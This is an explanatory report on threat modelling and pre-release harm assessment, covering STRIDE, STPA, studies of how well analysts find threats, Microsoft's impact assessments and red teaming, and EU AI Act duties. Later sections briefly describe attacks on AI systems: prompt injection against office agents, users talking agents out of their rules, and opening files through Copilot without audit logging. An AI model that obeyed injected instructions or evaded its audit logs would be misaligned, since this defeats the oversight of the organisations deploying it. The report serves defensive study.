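| **S**poofing | A stranger logs in as a patient. | Users and outside systems, processes |
| **T**ampering | Someone changes the branch in a refill order. | Processes, stores, flows |
| **R**epudiation | A customer collects tablets and denies ordering them. | Users and outside systems, processes |
| **I**nformation disclosure | A stranger learns what a patient takes. | Processes, stores, flows |
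| **D**enial of service | A flood of requests keeps patients from ordering. | Processes, stores, flows |
| **E**levation of privilege | A customer gets the chatbot to act with a pharmacist's rights. | Processes |

Suppose the pharmacy's diagram has one kind of user, one process (the chatbot), one database and four flows, two between the user and the chatbot and two between the chatbot and the database. The analyst has 23 combinations to consider: 2 categories for the user, 6 for the chatbot, 3 for the database and 3 for each flow. The outside service that texts the codes adds 2 more, and its two flows add 6, for a total of 31. Larger systems can produce very long lists.

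For each combination, the analyst consults a checklist of more specific threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe a standard set of 12 such checklists, arranged as trees. The analyst discards any threat that the system's stated security assumptions rule out and writes up the rest. STRIDE doesn't prescribe a format for the write-up, and Scandariato and colleagues used Sindre and Opdahl's template for misuse cases.

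The results depend heavily on the diagram. In Hernan and colleagues' example, a company collects sales data and stores its analysis in a database. The first version of the diagram shows nobody reading the database, because the customer who ordered the system had not mentioned any readers. Readers matter a great deal for security, since they might see things they shouldn't. The first version also shows the software on the salespeople's laptops. The second replaces it with an outside user, because an attacker can send the server anything and doesn't have to use the company's software.

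Breaking a system into parts can hide threats that appear only when the parts work together. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that a combination of safe parts is safe, and that joining systems often violates an assumption that held for one of them alone. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to beginners, who might not know all six categories, but warns that STRIDE does not replace thinking like an attacker.

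STRIDE also covers a narrower range of harms than the pharmacy needs. Each of its six categories corresponds to a security property, such as confidentiality or availability. If the chatbot tells a genuine customer to take three tablets, the customer may end up in hospital, but the case fits none of the categories. Nobody has pretended to be someone else, changed any data or seen anything secret.

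### Prompts from a deck of cards

*The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) takes a looser approach, with a deck of 42 cards for brainstorming. Of these, 13 cover attackers' motives, 11 their resources, 9 their methods and 9 the effects on people. A session from the University of Washington's *Threat Surfacing Activity* (2013) starts with a system description that contains no security analysis. Participants split into groups of three or four, read at least one card of each kind, and sort the cards by how relevant they are to the system.

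The cards can lead people to attackers they would not have thought of. For example, a group that combined the motive "desire or obsession" with the resource "inside knowledge" might well think of the abusive partner. Shevchenko and colleagues recommend them mainly for unusual situations, because the cards also produce many threats that turn out not to be real.

Some of the cards on human effects cover more than attacks. With one card in the University of Washington's *Human Impact* (2013), participants consider how a system might directly or indirectly affect people's emotional or mental wellbeing. A group could use it to discuss customers who become anxious because the chatbot lists every side effect. But the same card then covers unavailable data, unauthorised changes and breaches of confidentiality, so the group may soon return to discussing security.

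### Harm without an attacker

Safety engineers traditionally start from things that break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, the ways each could fail, and the effects of each failure on the rest of the system. They may also estimate how likely each failure is. At the pharmacy, they might note that the text-message service could deliver codes late, so that a patient cannot log in and misses a dose. A common variant covers only failures that could lead to a critical loss.

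The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which teaches a rival method, argues that this approach suits older electromechanical systems better than software. The approach assumes that components work independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. Engineers also have to treat failures as random events in order to combine their probabilities, but software and human failures do not fit that description well.

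Accidents can also happen when every component does what its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the movement of the boat triggered the device, and they couldn't drive off. An analyst checking the device for failures would have found nothing wrong. A diagram from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, also distinguishes reliability from safety, because a failure can be harmless and harm can occur without a failure.

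Leveson and Thomas's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to some process and receives feedback about it. From the feedback it forms a picture of the process, known as its process model, and this picture can be wrong. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to avoid. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, and turn each hazard round into a constraint.
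2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the controllers in order of authority, with commands going down and feedback going up.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they look for circumstances in which giving it, or not giving it, would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might act unsafely, and why the system might fail to carry out a safe command.

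*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies the method to the Mars Polar Lander. The loss was the crash of the spacecraft, and the unsafe control action was the computer's command to switch off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The computer gave this command because its process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground. Sensors in the legs had registered a landing when the legs shook as they unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

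The pharmacy's analysts might name injury to a customer as a loss. One hazard is that a customer has a medicine that her doctor has told her to stop taking, and another is that she runs out of one she needs. They then take the chatbot's command "place a refill order" and go through the four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- **Not giving it:** the chatbot does not place the order when a patient is about to run out of heart tablets.
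- **Giving it:** the chatbot orders a medicine that the doctor has stopped.
- **Wrong time or order:** the chatbot places the order only after the patient has run out.
- **Wrong duration:** this does not apply, because placing an order is a single event.

To build a loss scenario, the analysts ask why the chatbot would order a medicine that the doctor has stopped. Perhaps the doctor cancels a blood thinner in the morning, but the pharmacy updates its records only at night. In the afternoon the patient, who has misunderstood the doctor, asks for a refill. The pharmacy's records still show two refills left, so the chatbot places the order. Every component worked as specified, so FMEA would probably miss the problem. The pharmacy chain could require the branch to check for cancelled prescriptions before handing over any medicine.

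Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. They also describe the four types of unsafe action as provably complete, which means that every wrong command fits one of them, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make a command wrong. Someone who does not know that records update overnight may never think of the blood thinner case. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because newcomers can get stuck at that point.

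STPA is attractive for general-purpose models because it does not require a full list of uses. Analysts must still list the losses, and they have no reason to look for the causes of a loss they leave out.

### Products that work as designed

Suppose the chatbot works so well that the pharmacy chain shortens its counter hours. Customers who have no phone, or cannot use one easily, then struggle to get their medicines. Nobody has attacked the system and no component has failed, so the harm fits none of STRIDE's categories and an engineer doing FMEA would have nothing to start from. It could appear in an anti-goal tree only if the analysts had written down the goal that every customer can get medicines. Van Lamsweerde normally begins with security goals, although in one of his cases he started from the business goal that customers pay for what they receive.

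Analysts using STPA are more likely to find this harm, because they can count anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, and their control structure can include the managers who set opening hours. But they would need to hear from a customer without a phone, or from someone who knows such customers, when they list the losses.

Analysts may also be slow to suspect their own employer. The pharmacy chain could use the chatbot to promote its own brand of painkillers, or sell advertisers a list of who takes which drugs, but a data flow diagram usually puts the chain's own programs on the trusted side of the boundary. Liu and colleagues' list of possible attackers includes insurers and drug companies, and their rule of presuming every actor guilty would require an analyst to add the pharmacy chain too.

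## How many threats do analysts find, and does finding them prevent attacks?

Security researchers have tested several of these methods by giving teams a description of a system and grading the threats they list. Most of these tests cover only the first of the five steps in preventing a harm, which is thinking of it. A few studies of real organisations also examine the safeguards that followed and the attacks those safeguards stopped.

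### STRIDE in the classroom

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They had attended three 2.5-hour lectures, more training than most practitioners at Microsoft received. They worked from about 50 pages of documents and had a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Much of their final grade depended on the course's projects.

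Two of the researchers independently assessed all 260 reported threats and disagreed on fewer than 4%. The average team reported 26 threats, of which 21 were valid. Average precision was 81%, but average recall was only 36%. Finding one valid threat took about 33 minutes of a student's time, and writing it up as a misuse case took about the same amount of time.

Teams varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, but it also reported 15 wrong ones. The worst found 8 and missed 52. The median recall was about 26%, lower than the 36% average because the best team pulled the average up.

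The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of valid threats it found. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them, perhaps because they had a better idea of how much there was to find. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A product team that felt the same way would probably stop looking too soon.

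The researchers also checked whether the teams kept forgetting the same threats, and found no such pattern in the two categories with the most omissions. The teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, with 20 entries to consider for denial of service alone. If different teams miss different threats, merging their lists should help a lot. Four typical teams that each found 26% of the threats independently would together miss 0.74⁴, or about 30%, and so find about 70%. Real teams with the same training would probably overlap more, so merging their lists would help less.

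The researchers measured recall against the entries in STRIDE's own catalogue of threats that they judged applicable to the publishing system, not against real attacks. They counted an entry as overlooked only if a team gave no example of it. A team that mentioned eavesdropping on one connection therefore got full credit for that entry, even if a real attacker would have chosen another connection. Listing every threat to every part of the diagram would have produced 214 threats on average, which the researchers thought might be unmanageable.

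The answer key also counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that thought of a real attack missing from the catalogue would have lost precision and gained no recall. The 36% therefore measures how thoroughly students covered the catalogue. Their recall of the attacks the newspaper would actually have faced could have been higher or lower.

In the third year, 16 more students added login and access controls to the same system and then analysed it. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and they found only 0.5 valid threats an hour. Precision was 76% and recall was 31%. These figures are rough because they come from four teams and a single marker, but they suggest that the low recall was not limited to a system without any security.

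### What counts as a wrong threat

Later tests of STRIDE found much lower precision. In 2018 Tuma and Scandariato compared two versions of it with 110 students. In one version, analysts examine each part of the diagram separately, and in the other they examine each interaction, such as a sensor sending a reading to a hub. Precision was 62% and 58%. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and found lower precision, 40% and 43%. Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two versions.

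The students in the repetition worked mostly in pairs instead of larger teams and had about half as much time. Mbaka and Tuma also marked strictly, counting a threat as wrong if the students had not described it, even if they had matched the right kind of threat to the right part of the system. One pair handed in 70 threats, 63 of which counted as wrong, probably for this reason. Two other pairs had no valid threats.

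Professionals can also describe threats vaguely. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven car industry experts analysing a phone app that installs software updates on vehicles. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE and wrote down 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 of them correct and 15 too vague to assess. One entry read, "The phone can be hacked", and the team had not discussed how.

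The team's precision was 100% because the researchers left the vague threats out of the calculation. Counting them as wrong would have lowered it to 12/27, or 44%, about the same as for Mbaka and Tuma's students. For a company, listing a vague threat may be worse than leaving it out, because it makes the list look more complete but nobody can design a safeguard or a test for it.

The other team, which had four members, used a "risk-first" version of STRIDE. They first chose the assets that most needed protection, then traced those through the diagram and ignored threats to anything less important. They recorded only 13 threats, but all were correct and 8 were high priority. The STRIDE team found 4 high-priority threats, all of which the risk-first team also found.

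This would be an important advantage, since recall doesn't measure severity. But only one team used each method. Scandariato and colleagues found that the number of valid threats ranged from 8 to 53 among teams using the same method on the same system, so a gap between 4 and 8 could easily come from differences between the teams. The risk-first team also had an extra member, and four of the five researchers had helped design the risk-first method. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They chose to study two teams closely rather than many superficially, which helps explain how experts find threats but can't establish which method is better.

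### Comparing the methods

In larger experiments in 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, using 63 students. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees. Opdahl and Sindre had no obvious reason to favour that result, since misuse cases were their own method. But as Scandariato and colleagues point out, they did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so the longer lists may not have been better.

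In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Karpati, Redda and colleagues, including Opdahl and Sindre, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, but misuse cases drew out more threats from the early stages of development. The researchers recommend using both. One possible explanation for the results is that attack trees lead analysts to keep dividing an attack into technical variants, which lengthens the list, while misuse cases keep them thinking about what the system is for.

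A single experiment on a method can mislead. Mbaka and Tuma describe experiments in which Labunets and colleagues compared CORAS, a method that uses diagrams, with a method that uses text. In the first experiment, students found more threats with CORAS. In the second, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality.

A method's popularity is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), 38 bachelor's students tried three kinds of diagram and found both CORAS and attack-defence trees, which add the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree, broadly acceptable. Acceptability matters to a company that wants its staff to use a method, but Scandariato and colleagues' students were fairly comfortable with STRIDE and still missed most of the threats.

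The largest comparison of threat modeling methods comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, describes how more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, analysed an aircraft maintenance app and a system of drones. Each team learned one method and used it on one system, then learned a second method and used it on the other system. The researchers compared the teams' threats with a list that professionals had drawn up. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* reports the results more fully.

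| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | False positives | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Depended on the team | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, counting every team's finds together | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited range | Few | High |

The STRIDE results seemed to depend more on the team's members and their backgrounds than on the method. With Persona non Grata, in which analysts write portraits of unwanted users, different teams tended to find the same threats and miss the same ones. A company using Persona non Grata could therefore predict fairly well what one team would find, but would gain less from adding a second team.

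The result for the Security Cards is less impressive than it looks because it combines the threats found by 23 teams. If each team has a 10% chance of reporting a certain type of threat, the chance that at least one of 23 teams reports it is 1 − 0.9²³, or 91%, but with 13 teams it is only 75%. The Security Cards could therefore have seemed to cover more than STRIDE even if the two methods were equally good. A company usually has one team, and teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods.

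The false positives are also uncertain. Mead notes that threats missing from the professionals' list might be mistakes or might just be unusual, which is the same difficulty as with the STRIDE catalogue. Counting unusual threats as false positives is probably most unfair to the Security Cards, which are meant to prompt unusual ideas.

The institute then combined the methods. In its hybrid, a group uses the cards to collect as many ideas as possible, describes the people who might carry out each attack, and then drops attackers who are unlikely or have no realistic way in. This could remove many false positives while keeping the cards' wide range, though it could also remove the strange but real threats that the cards had helped people find. Mead's *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* reports that the institute later tried the method on a medium-sized real project, but had adapted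 it to the managers' interests and could draw no general conclusions.

### Students, professionals and language models

Most participants in these experiments were students, who may not perform like professionals. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (2019) compared the two using bow-tie analysis, a safety method in which analysts draw an unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. As a group, graduate students found most of the threats that security experts found, and some others. The students concentrated on preventing attacks, while the experts gave more thought to what to do after an attack had succeeded.

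That comparison used a familiar kind of system with clear limits, and it pooled the students' ideas. It supports using students to find out which threats people can think of. Karpati and colleagues found that practitioners and students ranked methods the same way, which gives some reason to trust student experiments that rank methods. Applying the students' recall of 36% to a company is harder to justify. Professionals know their own product and its history, which should help them, but they may have less time and take more for granted.

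Language models could make checking threats the slow part of the work, because a model can write a long list in seconds and someone then has to decide which threats are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which participants judge whether threats are valid. The researchers will vary whether participants have a diagram of the system and advice from a language model. They expect participants who trust the model's first answer to accept more false threats, because models can make things up, and more sceptical participants to do better.

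An AI model tested on finding threats has probably seen STRIDE's categories and checklists in training, since they have been in print for years. If researchers used the same catalogue as the answer key, the model might achieve high recall just by reproducing memorized entries. A better test would use attacks made public after the model was trained, on systems whose weaknesses nobody had described before.

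### From a list to a safeguard

Even a complete list of threats prevents attacks only if someone acts on it. Scandariato and colleagues could study this step on a small scale in the third year of their course, when four teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE.

Before the analysis, all four teams assumed that some kind of login existed and did not address how the system would identify its users, although the instructions had told them to. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expired, and encrypted connections for login details. They also considered how customers could tell the real service from a fake one. However, some requirements became too technical and prescribed a design instead of stating a need.

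STRIDE may have caused this improvement, but the teams had also spent an average of 74 hours on the task. Rereading the documents for that long might also have helped, and the study had no comparison team that did only that.

STRIDE's list of six threat categories may have little effect in companies. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, energy and transport. STRIDE was the most common method, but teams often used the categories loosely, without going through every part of the diagram. A session usually ended when nobody could think of anything else or the team had covered every part. Scandariato and colleagues' figures come from students who had to follow every step, so they may not reflect how STRIDE performs at work.

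What happened after an analysis depended largely on the development team and its product owner, who decides what the team works on. One specialist said that the product owner "doesn't think that's exciting enough right now". Because the security staff had a backlog, many sessions dealt with software already in use, when some problems were almost impossible to fix. Teams rarely returned to an analysis after the product changed. Testers hired to try to break into the system often found threats that the team had listed but never dealt with.

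The specialists feared that teams required to do the analysis would do the minimum and write less down. Several valued the discussion more than the document, because developers learned to think about what could go wrong. If they are right, counting the threats on a list underestimates the benefit, but none of the experiments measured whether developers who took part later wrote safer software.

Interview participants at one organisation also said that threat modelling during the purchase of a system had later prevented a particular ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. This is a plausible example of foresight working. But the interviewers reached all the participants through a government security agency, and all of them worked on security, so they were more likely than most to believe in the method. Participants also said that it was challenging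 to demonstrate the method's effectiveness.

### Attacks on New York

The best evidence on whether finding threats prevents attacks comes from New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 volunteers there, about 37% of the agency's staff, and followed the results for 120 days (*The Battle for New York*).

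The employees used Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE or misuse cases. Each employee chose the one asset the rest of their work depended on, listed what it needed to function, and asked how an attacker or an accident could make each of those things fail. They then wrote a defence plan. Most technical staff chose a security tool as their asset, but several support staff chose something less tangible, such as funding or relationships with other organisations.

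After an hour's class, the employees took an average of 37 minutes to complete the analysis. They proposed 147 safeguards. They said 33% of these were new to the city, 31% improved on existing ones, and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 23 of the 25 descriptions of threats were accurate and that 16 of the 25 plans were detailed enough to carry out immediately. Nobody measured what share of all the threats the employees found, so they may have missed serious ones.

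Unlike the Dutch organisations, New York followed up at once. Within a week of finishing their analyses, employees had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent tasks, which leaders used to track progress. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 employees had implemented at least one of their safeguards. Stevens and colleagues could then examine three of the changes using the city's records.

The first change was a second login step for 80 accounts, in addition to a password. Over the 120 days, someone abroad tried to take over seven accounts with special privileges. The second step stopped five of these attempts, and the system blocked the other two after too many wrong passwords. For the second change, the city held a 24-hour trial and invited outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its websites. Seventeen took part and found three previously unknown flaws, which the city fixed.

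For the third change, the city installed 1,331 monitoring programs on machines it had not monitored before. These detected 541 attempts to break in, and staff were able to respond to all of them. The monitoring system rated 59 as critical and 135 as highly severe. The engineer in charge believed that any of the 541 could have led to a successful attack or put a system out of action.

Unlike any of the classroom experiments, these results cover all five steps, from thinking of a threat to having a safeguard that works. The five accounts are the most convincing evidence, because the attackers had apparently got past the password and only the new safeguard blocked them. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret. Nobody had monitored those machines before, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and the number of attempts detected depends partly on how many machines are monitored.

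The study also had no comparison group. The city might have introduced a second login step and better monitoring that year anyway, since both were already standard precautions. Stevens and colleagues consider it important that the city lacked such basic measures despite following the applicable security standards, but a one-page checklist might have revealed measures that basic just as well. The main benefit may instead have come from giving 25 people two hours to think about security and having their leaders listen to them.

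A stronger test would compare similar organisations, or departments that do not share their defences. Researchers could assign some at random to threat modelling, others to a checklist that takes equally long, and the rest to their usual work. They would monitor every group in the same way, so that better detection did not look like more attacks, and count all successful attacks, including those nobody had predicted. A test for product developers would have to start before release and continue long enough for attackers to find the product's weaknesses.

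Without such a test, the case for any particular method is weak. There is better evidence for having several people analyse the product separately and merging their lists, because individual teams miss many threats and often miss different ones. All of these studies concern security, so they don't measure how well analysts find other kinds of harm.

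## How do AI companies look for harms before release, and what must they foresee by law?

AI companies use impact assessments to look for harms that a threat analysis with STRIDE would probably miss, such as a hospital's software giving poorer patients less time in bed. In these structured documents, a developer records a product's intended uses, the people affected, the possible harms and the planned safeguards. One of the most detailed public examples is a 17-page template from Microsoft (2022). The company required its teams to complete it for every AI system early in development.

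### A bed planner goes through review

The guide that Microsoft (2022) published with the template describes an imaginary team building HEROS, a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Staff would use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators would use them to schedule nurses' shifts.

The team first lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, then sorts the uses into three groups. Intended uses are those the team designs and tests for. Misuses include hacking, deliberate harm and honest mistakes. "Unsupported" uses are those the team can reasonably foresee but has not designed or tested the system for. With HEROS, an insurer might refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay, or staff might turn patients away because the system predicts a full hospital. An analyst who tied every misuse case to a listed use, as Dashti and Radomirović recommend,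 could easily miss the insurer's refusal to pay.

Next, the team lists the people affected by each intended use. Microsoft supplies ten prompts, which cover bystanders, families and malicious actors as well as users. The HEROS team separates emergency patients from those with scheduled operations, because the system has less information about emergency patients and the staff treating them are under more stress. It leaves out past patients, reasoning that their data is anonymous and the finished system cannot affect them. This reasoning may overlook privacy risks. Galinkin describes attacks that reveal whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, and people can sometimes identify patients from anonymous medical records.

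The team then lists how each group could benefit or suffer. One harm on the HEROS list concerns patients with low incomes. In the past they may have gone home early because they couldn't afford to stay, so the system may predict short stays for them even when they are very ill, and they could lose their beds. The team considers checking whether the system performs equally well for poorer patients, but chooses instead to check whether it gives them less. A system that correctly predicts that poorer patients will leave early would pass an accuracy test but still take away their beds.

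Microsoft's fairness prompts cover worse service for some groups, unfair allocation of resources, and demeaning or stereotyped portrayals. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found the same three types of harm, plus harms between people, such as stalking, and harms to society. They warn that any such classification draws attention to some harms over others. A team that used only the fairness prompts could miss an abusive partner who spies through a pharmacy's chatbot. Microsoft's prompt about malicious actors might not help, since its example is hackers.

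The procedure is weaker for products with many uses. For a "platform technology", Microsoft advises teams to list one or a few example uses and lets them describe the people affected in terms as broad as "end user".

### Ratings, safeguards and sign-off

Microsoft's template has no column for how severe or likely each harm is, so the team can't record on it which of a system's harms matter most. It instead has a coarse test of severity for the system as a whole. The team must notify a central office if use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. All the HEROS uses meet this test.

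A likelihood rating would help, but before release it is often little more than a guess. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot will have 100,000 conversations a month, and customers will mention a dose in 1% of them, or 1,000. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice in one in 200 of those, that is 5 unsafe answers a month. If the true rate is one in 20, it is 50. The pharmacy can narrow this range by testing the chatbot on questions about doses.

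For each harm, the team then proposes a safeguard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how this worked for Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. The developers worried that users would leave out important facts. Someone with a sore calf, for instance, might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. So they designed the service to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate the service, and in May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States, where it had done its user research.

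The last step is sign-off. On the 2022 form, each reviewer confirms that people with different kinds of expertise worked on the document, and a manager checks at least that it is complete. Both statements can be true even when the list of harms has large gaps. The approvals come before development begins, and the team must update the assessment every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

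Microsoft has since rewritten the standard behind the template, partly because AI agents combine many models and tools in ways that a review of a single model can miss. Its staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review in the year to June 2026. To cope with the volume, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software sends them the requirements that apply. A wrong answer could result in requirements that are too lenient for a dangerous product, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks.

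### Lighter methods

A small team may not have time for a 17-page form. In Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide to what it calls harms modelling, developers complete four sentence patterns, one each for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. For the pharmacy's chatbot, a team might write:

- **Intended use:** If the order check was used to confirm that a medicine is ready, a customer who shares a phone could have her prescription revealed to her family.
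- **Unintended use:** If a customer tried to use the chatbot to ask about a missed dose, he could take too much.
- **System error:** If the refill function failed when a patient ordered heart tablets, she could run out.
- **Misuse:** An abusive partner could use the order check to find out where a customer will be.

The patterns make it harder to write entries like "The phone can be hacked", which Tuma and colleagues found too vague to assess. Each sentence has to name a feature, a person and a harm, which is nearly enough detail to design a test.

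Consequence scanning is an even looser method, a workshop that a product team can repeat as its work goes on. Doteveryone, a British think tank, published it in 2019. Participants discuss the possible intended and unintended consequences of a product or feature, which good ones they want to encourage, and which bad ones they want to reduce. They also sort the consequences into those they can act on themselves, those they can only influence, and those they can only monitor.

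Because participants start with consequences, they can include harms from a product that works perfectly. For example, a pharmacy might shorten its counter hours because its chatbot is successful. The developers can't set those hours, but they can raise the problem with the people who do.

### Attacking the product before release

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. They can't test for everything, so they need to know which harms matter for the product. Members of Microsoft's red team make this the first of eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The same model needs different tests when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. The team finds it productive to start from a harmful outcome and work backwards to the ways of causing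 it, much as van Lamsweerde does with anti-goals.

Red teaming can also add new harms to the list. When models gain new abilities, existing benchmarks may not cover the resulting harms, and red teamers may have to define a new kind of harm. In one case, Bullwinkel and colleagues combined a language model with software that recognises and produces speech, to see whether the system could run a scam by talking to the victim.

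According to Microsoft, the developers of its image generator MAI-Image-1 considered child safety from the start. During testing, they noticed that the model could put children in a picture when the user had only implied them, for example by asking for people jumping on a trampoline. A safeguard that looked only for requests mentioning children would miss this. The developers made their filters stricter and accepted that this would block some harmless pictures.

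Sometimes the red team helps write the list of risks, as it did for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars at work. The main risks it identified with Microsoft's reviewers were harmful content, inaccuracy, attempts by users to talk the agent out of its rules, and malicious instructions hidden in the documents or web pages it reads. These risks would apply to almost any office agent, but the safeguards are more specific. Cowork has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to assess an employee's performance. Microsoft reports that its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much risk remained.

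The central red team is also small compared with the number of products. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews in a year. Most products probably rely on tests by their own developers, which cover only the problems those developers thought of. Outsiders may find flaws that the company missed. For example, external researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without being recorded in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

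### What European law requires developers to foresee

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to anticipate misuse. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The developer specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It can therefore narrow that purpose by writing stricter instructions, but it is still responsible for predictable departures from them.

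Article 9 applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Their developers have to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must then evaluate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and test the system before release. They also have to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people, and revise the analysis as they learn from actual use.

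The Act's definition of misuse does not match Microsoft's categories. If an insurer used HEROS to refuse payment, that would be misuse under the Act because it is a predictable departure from the system's intended purpose, but the HEROS team classed it as an unsupported use. The 2022 form requires a team to explain how each misuse would affect each group of people, but only to list unsupported uses and check them against the three triggers. If HEROS counted as high-risk, its developer would also have to evaluate the insurer's behaviour.

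Developers do not yet have to comply with Article 9. The definition has applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Developers who follow an official standard can presume that they comply, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

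Article 9 may not fully apply to some products. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the European Commission a new power to limit the article where other product laws already protect people equally well. The article probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's order chatbot, since tracking orders isn't on the list of high-risk uses. General-purpose models have separate duties, for which the EU has a voluntary code of practice.

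One duty to foresee misuse is already in force. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Users of the chatbot Grok had made such intimate images from photographs of women. A developer breaks the law by building a system for this purpose, but also if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

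Under the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round the safeguards in foreseeable ways. A developer therefore has to predict both the misuse and how users will respond to its safeguards, as in the game of move and countermove that Alexander recommends. The preamble also lists red teaming as one legitimate reason national law may allow someone to generate abuse material, since a tester might otherwise commit a crime by checking whether a safeguard works.

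The Digital Services Act places a further duty on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks of their services every year, including illegal content and harm to children, elections and mental health. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A chatbot added to a large social network could easily be such a feature.

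### After someone has been hurt

Foreseeability also matters when a victim sues. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

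Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take three tablets and he falls ill. The pharmacy could point to its terms of use, which say that the chatbot is only for orders. But a customer ordering tablets might well ask how many to take, so a court could decide that the product should have been safe for that use. In general, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer can't use this defence merely because it didn't look for the defect.

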